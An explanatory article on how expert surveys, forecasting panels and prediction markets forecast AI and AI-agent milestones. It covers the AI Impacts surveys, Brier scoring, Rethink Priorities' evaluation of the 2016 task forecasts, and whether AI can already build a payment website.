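# Expert Surveys and Prediction Markets on Autonomous AI Agent Milestones

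## What a milestone forecast is and how it is judged

An AI milestone forecast predicts when AI will be able to do a specific thing, giving either a date or a probability. AI researchers have made these forecasts in large surveys since 2016, and professional forecasters and traders now make them too. Many newer milestones concern AI agents, which are systems that use tools, such as a browser or a code editor, to take a series of actions toward a goal.

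One example is the question of when an AI system will build a working payment website from a specification, with no further human input. Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked researchers this in an October 2023 survey for the research project AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The resulting forecast depends heavily on who replies, on whether "will build" means that an AI system could build the site or has built it, on who decides that the site works, and on how some 250 different replies are combined into a single number.

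### Who answers, and what they gain

In a one-off survey, a research team questions a large group once and does not return to the same people. AI Impacts has run its survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly the same questions but new invitations each time. For the 2023 round, the team found 20,066 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

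The team offered respondents $50 for answering a questionnaire that it expected to take about 16 minutes, with no reward for accuracy. In *FAQ*, her account of the survey's methods, Grace explains that payment raises the response rate and so lowers the risk that people with particular opinions dominate the sample. She also advises readers to treat the answers as rough estimates.

These samples probably include few people who build agents for a living. In 2023, industry researchers replied at 61% of the average rate. In the December 2024 round, only 10% of those invited replied. The Hungarian business news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports that the survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts uses to compile its list.

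A repeated panel surveys the same people each time. The main one for AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys monthly. It includes experts, members of the public and superforecasters, whom the institute picks for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. If the average changes between two AI Impacts rounds, part of the change may come from different people answering. A panel lets researchers follow how each person's beliefs change, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as its main attraction. Panelists mostly have their track records at stake, since each person's forecasts accumulate and can be checked as the dates pass.

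Online platforms are open to almost anyone. On Metaculus, users give a probability for each question, and the site combines these into a "community prediction", a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. A user who is right gains points, a public record and, in some tournaments, a share of a cash prize. Metaculus is not a prediction market, because nobody on the site buys or sells anything. Its staff stress this point in *Less Noise, More Truth*.

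On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract on the payment website sells for 30 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 50%. She expects to gain 20 cents by buying, and her buying pushes the price up, which is why people read the price as the crowd's probability.

Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* that its traders profit only by being more accurate than whoever took the other side of the bet. Metaculus also gives points for absolute accuracy, so a user can earn points on a question that nobody else has forecast.

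Traders on Polymarket and Kalshi bet real money. 0xinsider's *Polymarket vs Metaculus*, a trading vendor's guide, puts Polymarket's active traders in the hundreds of thousands and Metaculus's active forecasters in the tens of thousands. The risk of losing money discourages careless guesses, but it works less well for distant dates. A contract on 2035 ties up a trader's cash for nine years, and unless the exchange pays interest, she may do better with a savings account even if she is sure the price is wrong.

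### Feasibility, demonstration and adoption

Grace and colleagues told respondents to call a task feasible when "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not any lab would choose to. By this definition, the payment website becomes feasible on the day a leading lab could start work on a system that can do the task and have it running within twelve months. Nobody can observe that day directly, and it can fall almost a year before the first working example, even if a lab starts at once and everything goes well.

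A demonstration is something people can check. Someone gives a system the specification, leaves it alone, and gets back a site that takes payments securely, along with enough of a record for an outsider to confirm that no person intervened. This proves that the task is feasible, but the lack of a demonstration is only weak evidence that it isn't, because perhaps nobody tried, or a company tried and kept quiet.

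Adoption means that shops that need a payment site usually have AI build it. For that to happen, customers have to trust the result, the price has to be acceptable, and someone has to take responsibility if a card number leaks. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander uses the term "diffusion gap" for the time between AI being able to do most knowledge work and AI doing a large part of it. He includes regulation, release dates and training a system for each particular use in that gap. He compares AI to the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from invaluable for most jobs to present in most jobs.

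Confusing feasibility with adoption can shift a forecast by years. AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility when it asks about the automation of whole occupations, but Grace and colleagues suspect that some still answer about adoption.

### How a question gets settled

Resolution criteria are the written rules for determining the answer to a forecasting question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts such questions in two steps. The software first writes a "proto-question", whose general meaning is clear but which cannot be settled objectively, and then adds precise criteria.

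To turn the payment website milestone into a question that can be resolved, someone would have to set a deadline, a specification, a security test and a judge. They would also have to set the number of attempts, because an AI may manage one good site in a hundred tries years before it manages nine in ten. Forecasts made under those two rules are about different events.

AI Impacts never had to resolve its version of the question, because no money or points depended on the answer. Respondents can therefore think about the capability without worrying about technicalities. But anyone who wants to score the forecast must choose the criteria after the fact, when that choice can determine whether the forecast counts as correct.

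Metaculus administrators settle questions by applying criteria written in advance. Polymarket uses an "optimistic oracle", a system in which a proposed answer stands unless somebody disputes it. Neither method fixes a badly written question, and platforms sometimes annul one, which means cancelling it without an answer. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%.

Their own set shows that this can happen even when the wording looks precise. An expert checked 100 of the machine-written questions and found three that needed annulment because their data sources had failed. A US government shutdown stopped data collection for one, and the named sources did not publish the required figures for the other two. Questions about AI agents run the same risk whenever they depend on a benchmark, because its owners may revise or abandon it before the deadline. A benchmark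 score is easy to check, but it may not closely reflect the ability that people wanted to forecast.

### From many answers to one date

The simplest summary of a group's answers is the median, which is the middle answer when they are sorted in order. One respondent who writes "the year 3000" barely changes the median but would make the ordinary average much later.

AI Impacts asks each respondent for three points on a probability curve instead of a single date. Half the respondents get the fixed-probabilities framing and give the number of years until the chance of a milestone reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half get the fixed-years framing and usually give the chance that the milestone arrives within 10, 20 and 50 years. The fixed-years framing tends to produce later dates. Nobody knows which framing is more accurate, so the team weights them equally.

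AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) fits a gamma distribution, a standard two-parameter curve, to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and climbs towards 100%. The survey defines the aggregate forecast as the average of these curves. A headline such as "50% by a certain year" gives the year in which the average curve crosses 50%.

The year in which an aggregate forecast reaches 50% can differ from both the median and the mean of respondents' own 50% dates, though all three fairly summarize the same people's views. For example, if three hypothetical respondents reach 50% in 2027, 2029 and 2060, the median of their dates is 2029 and the mean is about 2039. If their probabilities for 2030 are 90%, 60% and 0%, these average to 50%, so the aggregate forecast gives 2030.

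The curve must start at zero, so it cannot represent the belief that AI can already do the task. It must also approach 100% eventually, so the team entered 100 million years when a respondent wrote "never".

### The Brier score

Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all the questions:

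Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is its outcome. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the payment website milestone an 80% chance of being met by some date, and gives the milestone of a robot wiring a new house a 30% chance by the same date. Only the website milestone is met. The website forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the wiring forecast scores (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Someone who gave both a 50% chance would score 0.25, and someone who swapped the two probabilities would score 0.565.

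The Brier score squares the gap so that a forecaster expects the best score when she reports the probability she believes. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper". A more obvious rule would award her the probability she gave to whatever happened, but Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses that rule as its example of a bad one. If she believes 80% and reports 80%, she expects 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points. If she reports 100%, she expects 0.8 points, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when she reports 80%, and rises to 0.20 when she reports 100%.

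Whether a score is good depends on the questions. About 29% of the 1,499 events in Bosse and colleagues' question set happened, so a forecaster who gave every event a 29% chance would score about 0.21. The best AI forecaster in their main comparison scored 0.134.

A handful of questions is too few to distinguish a good forecaster from a lucky one. If the true chance of each event is 70%, someone who says 70% will beat someone who says 60% by an average of 0.01 per question on the Brier score, but chance shifts the gap on any one question by far more. The difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent questions. There are only dozens of agent milestones, and they are far from independent, since one strong new model can reach several at once.

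### Time horizons

Some newer questions use a scale instead of a single task. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of software tasks and then runs a model on the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50% success, and its 80% time horizon is defined the same way.

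The 80% horizon is always shorter than the 50% horizon, because a model succeeds more often on shorter tasks. For example, a model's odds of success might halve each time the task length doubles. If its odds are even on eight-hour tasks, they are 2 to 1 on four-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is then eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. The two horizons would be closer together if the model's odds fell more steeply with task length.

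The hours are human working hours. The model may finish much faster, and an eight-hour horizon does not mean it can run unattended for a working day. Even at the 80% horizon, it fails one task in five, which is a high failure rate for anyone who wants it to build payment websites without checking them. LEAP's panelists forecast the 80% horizon, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

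### The surveys and question series

The respondent counts for the AI Impacts rounds come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

- 2016: first AI Impacts survey, 352 respondents.
- 2022: second AI Impacts survey, 738 respondents.
- October 2023: third AI Impacts survey, 2,778 respondents. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version two years later.
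- December 2024: fourth AI Impacts survey, 1,580 respondents after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. The results came out in September 2026.
- Summer 2025 onwards: LEAP, whose eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.
- 2025 and 2026: yearly surveys on AI progress by AI Digest, a publisher of explainers on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 2025 round.
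- Various dates: individual questions on Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi, each with its own opening date and deadline.

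## The tasks of the 2016 survey, scored against what happened

Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues reported AI Impacts' first survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Besides asking about AI that could do everything people do, the survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as translating a text or folding laundry. In February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, the research organisation Rethink Priorities judged which of the 32 tasks AI had achieved and gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the surveyed researchers did a little better than that. Judging a few disputed tasks differently could have made their score worse than 0.25.

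### The 32 tasks

The survey ran from May 3 to June 28, 2016. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. They forecast when each task would become feasible for a leading lab.

Eight of the tasks involve playing games or explaining the moves. The rest cover language, speech, images, music, mathematics, programming and robotics. Five of them are close to paid work or software work. The wordings below are from the later surveys. Grace and colleagues say these descriptions match those of 2016 apart from minor edits.

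- Phone banking: serve customers "as well as human operators can, without annoying customers more than humans". This includes one-off requests, such as help with ordering a replacement card.
- Python: write "concise, efficient, human-readable Python code to implement simple algorithms like quicksort", a standard method of sorting a list. The system gets only a specification of a sorted list and several examples of quicksort at work.
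- Translation: translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as a person "who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation".
- Transcription: write down speech in a variety of accents, in a noisy place, as well as a typical human can.
- Laundry: fold it "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee".

None of the 32 task descriptions from 2016 contains the phrase "without more input from humans", and only the one about proving publishable theorems requires the system to work "autonomously". AI Impacts introduced the phrase in the seven tasks it added in 2023, such as building a payment website. Six of the seven use those exact words and the other uses a close variant.

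The conditions in the 2016 descriptions mostly limit what the system may see or learn from. For example, it must beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played, and beat the best players of StarCraft 2, a fast strategy game, using only a video of the screen. A ban on human help would change little for a task with one short output, like a translated page, but it would matter for the high school history essay, which a person could assemble from the best paragraphs of several of the system's attempts. Rethink Priorities' analyst came across people doing something like this with ChatGPT in 2023, and the task description does not settle whether the result should count.

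### How the dates moved

The first repeat of the survey came three years later. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) invited all 2,652 people who had published at the 2018 meetings of the same two conferences. They received 524 replies, mostly in autumn 2019, and 296 of these contained usable forecasts. They also recontacted all 352 respondents from 2016, but could match only 49 people's answers across the two surveys.

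Respondents predicted earlier dates for many tasks than those in the 2016 survey. The year by which AI was given a 50% chance of being able to write a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list moved from 2059 to 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models may explain the change. Respondents were also more optimistic about AI assembling LEGO sets and composing a Top 40 song.

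The size of such shifts depends partly on the statistical method. Zhang and colleagues fitted a gamma curve to each person's answers, as AI Impacts does, but they drew the group's curve from the median of each parameter instead of averaging the curves. They reanalysed the 2016 data the same way to compare the two years. For 2016, Rethink Priorities simply took the median answer from the half of respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing, which gives 30 years for the bestseller, or 2046. The 13-year gap between 2046 and 2059 comes entirely from how analysts selected and combined answers to the same survey.

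By contrast, the peer-reviewed paper by Grace and colleagues compares 18 tasks with their 2016 dates and finds that 15 had moved later by AI Impacts' own 2022 and 2023 surveys, while 3 had moved earlier. Their preprint matches all 32 tasks to 2016 forecasts, and Rethink Priorities also tabulates these. Between 2022 and 2023, however, 21 of the 32 tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the 50% date moved 1.0 year earlier on average.

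The spread around that average is wide, with a standard deviation of 2.0 years. Grace and colleagues also tested each task separately among respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing. Seven of the 32 changes were statistically significant at the 5% level, all towards a shorter wait. With the most extreme answers excluded, the average wait for the bestselling novel fell by about six years, the largest change of any task.

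AI Impacts kept every old task in the later surveys, whether or not the team thought AI could already do it. This kept the list the same and meant the team didn't have to judge whether AI could already do each task, but it also pushed the dates later. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to win the World Series of Poker by 2019. A respondent in 2022 could not answer "2019", so the new date had to be later however well AI played poker. By the medians in Rethink Priorities' table, nine of the 32 tasks had 50% dates no later than mid-2022. The forecasts for those tasks could only move later, which probably accounts for some of the delay since 2016.

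Including finished tasks can also make the average shift understate how much respondents changed their forecasts. Suppose that AI had already achieved ten of the 32 tasks and that respondents, unaware of this, said "three years" in both 2022 and 2023. The surveys were about fourteen months apart, so the predicted dates for those ten tasks would move about 1.2 years later. The other 22 would then have to move two years earlier on average to produce the reported shift of 1.0 year. Nobody can calculate the actual shift for the unfinished tasks without first deciding which tasks were finished.

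Respondents seem to have missed some achievements. A commenter on Rethink Priorities' post complained that the 2022 respondents put several tasks about five years away, including some that ChatGPT could do within months and at least one that AI had clearly achieved before the survey. The commenter thought this suggested that the 2016 group's good score was luck. Rethink Priorities' analyst had looked at the 2022 data only briefly, but agreed that many forecasts looked bad.

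### How Rethink Priorities scored the forecasts

The score comes from a blog post that Rethink Priorities says it produced quickly and did not check to its usual standard. The analyst used only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the earliest date in the fixed-years framing was still three years away.

The survey's definition of feasibility allows a lab a year to build the system, so if a task became feasible 5.5 years after the survey, a lab should have had a working system by 6.5 years, in February 2023. The analyst therefore compared the forecasts for 5.5 years with what labs had publicly shown by then.

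By that cut-off, eight tasks had passed their 50% date, and one of these, winning at poker, had also passed its 90% date. All 32 tasks still entered the score, because a forecast that gives a task a 10% chance by the cut-off can also be checked against what happened.

The analyst then went through the tasks and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them and not the other 22, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15 achieved. The ten were:

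- grouping unseen kinds of objects
- making a video of a scene from a new angle
- transcribing speech
- sorting long lists
- writing simple Python
- answering factoid questions
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining a machine's moves in a game
- winning at poker

The forecasts implied that about nine of the tasks would be achieved within 5.5 years. Calculating a Brier score also requires a single probability for each task at 5.5 years, and few respondents' answers fell on exactly that date. AI Impacts would take the probability from a fitted curve, but Rethink Priorities fitted no curves. Its analyst rounded down to the last probability that the median respondent had reached by then, and assigned 10% to the four tasks for which the median respondent had not yet reached 10%.

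The Python task shows the effect of rounding. The median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. At 5.5 years, the forecast probability was between 10% and 50%, and the analyst rounded it down to 10%. He judged that AI had achieved the task, so the score was (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. Linear interpolation between the first two points would give a probability of 24% and a score of 0.57. If he had judged that AI could not do the task, the rounded forecast would have scored (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

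Of the 32 tasks, 24 ended up at 10%, seven at 50% and one, poker, at 90%. AI had achieved six of the tasks at 10%, which scored 0.81 each, and the other 18 scored 0.01 each. The seven at 50% scored 0.25 each, whether or not AI had achieved them, and poker scored 0.01. The total is 6.80, an average of 0.21 per task.

Rounding down treated the forecasters unfairly on Python, and the analyst thought it did so in general, but it helped them on tasks that AI had not achieved. For phone banking, a straight line gives 43% at the cut-off, which rounding lowered to 10%. Using straight lines for all 32 tasks, starting from zero on the day of the survey, gives a score of 0.22, so rounding made almost no difference overall.

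The post concludes that the researchers did "a fairly good job". It compares their score of 0.21 with 0.36, the expected score for choosing 10%, 50% or 90% at random. Always answering 50% also requires no knowledge, and it scores 0.25. About 31% of the tasks were achieved, and answering 31% every time would have matched the researchers' 0.21. Choosing that number would have required hindsight, so matching it is not a bad result. Still, the researchers' score owes more to a sensible estimate of the overall pace than to knowing which tasks would come first.

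They had some idea of the order, as the table shows.

| Forecast chance by the cut-off | Number of tasks | Judged achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10% to 49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50% to 89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

To test this, the analyst shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random once and got a score of 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so comparing 0.21 with this one unlucky shuffle makes the forecasts look better than they were.

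The analyst also multiplied the waiting time in every forecast by 1.5, which gave a score of 0.26, and divided it by 1.5, which gave 0.29. Applying the rounding rule to the published table gives lower scores of 0.24 and 0.25. In both versions, the researchers' original forecasts scored better than the altered ones, which is modest evidence that the researchers were neither much too hopeful nor much too cautious.

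The analyst found that AI had progressed faster than expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics, a pattern that matters for forecasts about AI agents. Four of the six successes that had been given only a 10% chance were tasks for a language model: writing Python, explaining game moves and answering two kinds of difficult question. The same technology lay behind all four, so they were hardly separate surprises.

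### The disputed judgements

The first version of the post gave a score of 0.19. The analyst changed two verdicts after readers objected, and the score became 0.21.

One was StarCraft 2. DeepMind's AlphaStar had beaten professionals, but it won only two games in three against the champion Serral, even with heavy restrictions on him. The analyst decided that "the best human players" meant the very best and changed the verdict from achieved to not achieved. A commenter thought either verdict was reasonable, arguing that DeepMind had limited how fast AlphaStar could act and that a lab could have removed the limit and trained a system to read the screen. The choice of verdict did not affect the score, because the forecast was 50% and scored 0.25 either way.

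The whole change came from the other task, explaining a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well. The analyst had thought AI could not do this. He then played Scrabble with ChatGPT, which explained its moves well. He also asked it to imagine watching Agent57, a game-playing system, play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* for ten seconds, and it described the imagined play clearly. He was "just about convinced" and changed the verdict. This is thin evidence, because the second test did not require ChatGPT to explain a real machine's choices. The new verdict raised the task's score from 0.01 to 0.81, which added 0.025 to the average across 32 tasks.

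Any other verdict on a task forecast at 10% carries the same weight, and several were debatable. One concerned the Python task, which says that the system is given only a specification and examples. Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had trained on public code that includes many copies of quicksort, but the analyst took "given" to mean what the system receives after training. Zach Stein-Perlman, a co-author of the later AI Impacts surveys, at first disagreed. For transcription, the analyst relied on OpenAI's Whisper, which he thought was at least as good as a typical person. A commenter who tried it on noisy speech in varied accents thought it did worse than a typical person.

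Two of the tasks could have been scored differently. The analyst decided that AI could not yet translate as well as an untrained bilingual, partly because three bilingual friends believed they still translated better. He also marked the history essay as not achieved because he could not find an essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. Soon afterwards he decided that Microsoft's new Bing chatbot could do the essay task, but he did not change the score because the deadline had passed.

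If Python, transcription and game explanations all counted as failures, the score would fall to 0.14. If all three counted as successes, along with translation and the essay, it would rise to 0.26, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. Judging AI more strictly makes the 2016 researchers look like better forecasters, because most of their probabilities for February 2023 were low.

The hard cut-off also affected the score for the essay forecast. Zhang and colleagues warn about "close-call counterfactuals", in which an event just misses its date and a nearly correct forecast scores badly. In this case, the near miss helped the forecasters. They had given the essay only a 10% chance after rounding, and it counted as a failure because Bing arrived slightly too late.

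The analyst counted only public demonstrations, so some of the 22 failures may have been feasible tasks that nobody tried. Researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best human players within six years at Angry Birds, a phone game in which players knock down towers with a catapult. No system had done so by 2023, which the analyst attributed mostly to a lack of serious attempts. He guessed, after less than 15 minutes' thought, that if top labs had attempted Angry Birds, laundry, a set of Atari games and Go with limited training a year earlier, they would have had a 40% to 50% chance of achieving two of the four.

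### The ten-year forecasts

The survey's tenth anniversary, in May and June 2026, was the 50% date for 15 tasks, including transcription, Python and the Top 40 song. Another 13 tasks had earlier dates, and the other four have later ones: the bestselling novel, publishable theorems, translation from a newly discovered language, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates.

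The ten-year forecasts can't be given a final score yet, because Rethink Priorities' rule gives a task that was feasible in mid-2026 until mid-2027 to appear in a working system. Tasks that have already been demonstrated can count as successes now, but the rest could still be demonstrated by then.

Rethink Priorities' method would also be uninformative for most of the tasks at this point, because it would give 19 of the 32 a probability of 50%, which scores 0.25 regardless of the outcome. Fitting curves would not help with the 15 tasks whose 50% date is exactly ten years, since a curve that passes through the median respondent's answers also gives 50% at ten years.

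The score would depend on the other 13 tasks. For nine of them, the median respondent gave at least a 90% chance of success within ten years. Rethink Priorities had already counted four of the nine as achieved: poker, factoid questions, sorting lists and grouping objects. The other five are phone banking, laundry, StarCraft from a video of the screen, Angry Birds, and beating novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' practice. If AI has achieved none of the four long-dated tasks, the ten-year score is 0.15 if it has achieved all five of these and 0.28 if it has achieved none of them.

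Each long-dated task that AI has achieved would add another 0.025. The Putnam forecast looks the most likely to be wrong, because the median respondent in 2016 gave AI only a 10% chance of achieving the task within 15 years and a 50% chance within 35. Grace and colleagues note that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system, won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. That contest is for school students, so the medal does not show that AI can achieve the Putnam task, but AI was evidently much closer to it than the surveyed researchers had expected.

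The fixed-years answers are a better test because those respondents gave a probability for year ten directly. Their median for the Top 40 song was 27.5%, while the other half of the sample's was 50%. The 27.5% forecast scores 0.53 if AI could compose such a song by mid-2026, and 0.08 if it couldn't. Rethink Priorities compared the two framings on ten tasks and found that the fixed-years answers implied later dates on five, the same dates on three and earlier dates on two. Scoring both halves would help show which framing is more accurate.

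A new scorer would still have to argue for each task's score individually, and phone banking would be among the hardest tasks to judge. The number of people still answering phones at banks is weak evidence because it measures adoption. Scoring the task as described requires comparing how well AI and human operators handle unusual requests and how much each annoys customers.

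## Building a payment website and patching a security flaw

Most of the seven tasks that AI Impacts added to its survey in October 2023 are much larger than the 32 older ones. The 2016 programming task requires a few lines of Python that sort a list, while one of the new tasks requires a complete website that takes payments. The ban on further human input also makes these tasks more like work for an AI agent.

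### The seven new tasks

The table gives the year in which the aggregate forecast of Grace and colleagues reaches a 50% chance that each task is feasible.

| Task | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Build a payment website from scratch | 2028 or earlier |
| Download an open-source language model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data) | 2028 or earlier |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used open-source project | 2033 or earlier |
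| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 2035 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 |
| Research and write a high-quality machine learning paper | 2042 |
| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 |

The last four dates come from adding the preprint's waiting times of 12, 17, 19 and 27 years to 2023. The date for the security flaw is only an upper limit. The preprint names six of the 39 tasks that the group expected to take more than ten years, and the flaw isn't among them. (Elsewhere the preprint puts the number of such tasks at four, which doesn't fit its own list.)

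The preprint describes the website task as "autonomously constructing a payment processing site from scratch" and counts it among the "economically very valuable" tasks. In the other software task, the system has to discover a security flaw in open-source software that more than 100,000 people use, and then repair it, "without more input from humans". Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it. Respondents read fuller descriptions of both tasks, which the preprint reprints in an appendix and which are a better basis for scoring the forecasts.

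AI Impacts tested and revised the new questions over several rounds of spoken interviews with computer science graduate students and others. Such interviews can reveal where people misread a question.

### What "feasible" allows

In the survey, a task is "feasible" if a leading lab could implement it within a year, which is a lower bar than "AI can build payment websites" might suggest.

Cost hardly affects whether a task counts as feasible. The website task would be feasible even if a leading lab could build the system only by spending millions of dollars on computing. The survey's question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is stricter, because it requires machines to do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". A payment website could therefore be feasible years before any shop would save money by ordering one from an AI.

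The lab may also build a system for this one purpose. It could train a model on thousands of payment sites and never sell it, so the products on sale in a given year can do less than what is feasible.

The definition doesn't specify a required success rate either. Respondents who pictured a dependable product would have given later dates than those who pictured a single success, and the published average mixes the two.

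### Turning three answers into a curve

Each respondent forecast four of the 39 tasks, so each task received about 250 estimates. AI Impacts then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgement calls.

A gamma curve spreads the probability over the waiting time *t*, in years, according to this formula:

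f(t) = t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) × θ^k)

*k* sets the shape of the curve and *θ* stretches it along the time axis. The denominator makes the total probability equal 1. If *k* is 1, a task that isn't yet feasible has the same chance of becoming feasible in the next year no matter how long people have waited. If *k* is above 1, that chance starts low and rises over time. The area under the curve up to a given year is the probability that the task is feasible by then.

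An imaginary respondent in the fixed-probabilities half of the survey might give the website a 10% chance of being feasible within 2 years, a 50% chance within 5 and a 90% chance within 12. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points exactly, and the software finds a close fit instead. With *k* = 2 and *θ* = 3, the probability of feasibility within *t* years is 1 − (1 + t/3) × e^(−t/3), which gives 14% at 2 years, 50% at 5 and 91% at 12.

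A second imaginary respondent is in the fixed-years half. Asked for the chance that the website is feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years, she answers 60%, 84% and 99%. A curve with *k* = 1 and *θ* = 10.9 fits all three answers almost perfectly. It also gives a 37% chance within five years, a period she wasn't asked about.

Averaging the two curves gives 43% at five years, and the average crosses 50% after about 5.9 years.

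The second respondent illustrates a weakness in the 2028 date. About half the people who forecast the website were asked about fixed years, the earliest of which was usually 2033, ten years away. Their contribution to the 2028 figure comes from the part of the gamma curve between zero and their first answer, so it depends on the analyst's choice of curve as well as on their opinions.

That part of the curve can fall when a respondent becomes more optimistic about AI. Suppose the second respondent raised her 20-year answer from 84% to 91% and left her 10-year answer at 60%. A gamma curve through her two answers would then give only about 27% at five years, down from 37%, because a gamma curve that climbs more steeply between years 10 and 20 also starts more slowly.

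The fixed-probabilities half doesn't have this problem, since a respondent who expected the website in three years could say so. That half is probably the better guide for near-term software tasks, even though AI Impacts weights both halves equally.

### What the ranges mean

The preprint's main chart shows a range for every task, from the year the aggregate forecast reaches 25% to the year it reaches 75%. Grace and colleagues warn that this range represents the uncertainty respondents expressed, not a margin of error on the 50% date.

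The range between the 25% and 75% points can be much wider than the sampling error. A hypothetical aggregate curve with *k* = 1 that reaches 50% five years after the survey would pass 25% after about two years and 75% after ten, so its range would run from late 2025 to late 2033. If respondents' individual probabilities for 2028 had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the average across 250 respondents would have a standard error of 1.9 points. The curve rises by about 7 points a year around its 50% point, so this error amounts to roughly three months.

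Surveying more researchers would shrink those three months further, but it would not narrow the eight-year range or reduce the chance that the whole group is wrong. Grace and colleagues note that respondents often disagree so widely that few of them can be close to the truth, and that they are experts in AI with no known special skill at forecasting. They defend the aggregate by citing evidence from other fields that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

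### The missing second forecast

The seven tasks have no forecasts from before 2023, so within this series only the December 2024 survey can show whether researchers changed their forecasts for these tasks. Portfolio's account of that survey gives new dates for the broadest questions but none for the website or the security flaw.

Changes in the HLMI forecast are a poor substitute for forecasts of individual tasks. According to Portfolio, the 50% date for HLMI moved five years earlier, from 2047 to 2042. But when that date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, the dates for the 32 older tasks moved by an average of only one year. If the task dates had moved in the same proportion in 2024, they would be less than five months earlier. The HLMI result therefore doesn't show that researchers now expect the payment website in 2023, or that they think it has already arrived.

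The two surveys were fourteen months apart, so if the new date is still 2028, the expected wait has shrunk from about five years to about four.

Even the newer answers predate the coding systems of 2025 and 2026. Portfolio notes that the answers were more than 18 months old at publication.

### Whether AI can already build the website

AI Impacts gave the question no official resolution, so a reader has to compare the evidence with each part of the description.

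"Payment processing" is the most ambiguous part. Many online shops pass the customer's card details to a payment company, which moves the money, while the shop's own software handles the basket, the order and the refund. Building such a shop is well understood, and the web has many examples. But a "payment processing site" could also mean the payment company's own site, which has to keep financial records and connect to banks. Part of that work isn't programming, because banks want a contract with a legally responsible company. The preprint's phrase "coding an entire payment processing site from scratch" suggests that the software alone would be enough, perhaps tested with simulated payments.

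"From scratch" can also be read strictly or loosely. Human programmers almost always build on free libraries written by other people, so it would be odd to forbid an AI system to do so. But changing the colours of a finished shop template clearly shouldn't count.

The most relevant kind of benchmark gives a model a written specification, leaves it to build a whole web application and then tests the result. A success meets the conditions that the system works from scratch, builds the entire site and gets no further human input. But it meets the payment condition only for some applications, and not for a booking calendar or a recipe site.

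A high average score on such a benchmark can also hide how many sites are broken. If a site has to get 20 steps right, from creating an account to issuing a refund, and the system gets each one right 97% of the time, then all 20 will work in only 54% of its sites, assuming the errors are independent.

Tests that click through a site also provide little evidence of its security. A customer may be able to pay without trouble even if a stranger can read her orders by changing a number in the page address. For a site that handles money, an expert review or a deliberate attempt to break in would be much better evidence than a successful checkout.

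Other evidence covers less of the description. A benchmark that asks a model to fix single faults in existing software doesn't test whether it can build anything from scratch. A developer's video of a finished shop may show work that meets every condition or almost none, depending on how many attempts failed first and whether someone fixed problems between takes. A real shop running on AI-written code shows that the code works for customers, but its owner has probably asked for dozens of changes along the way.

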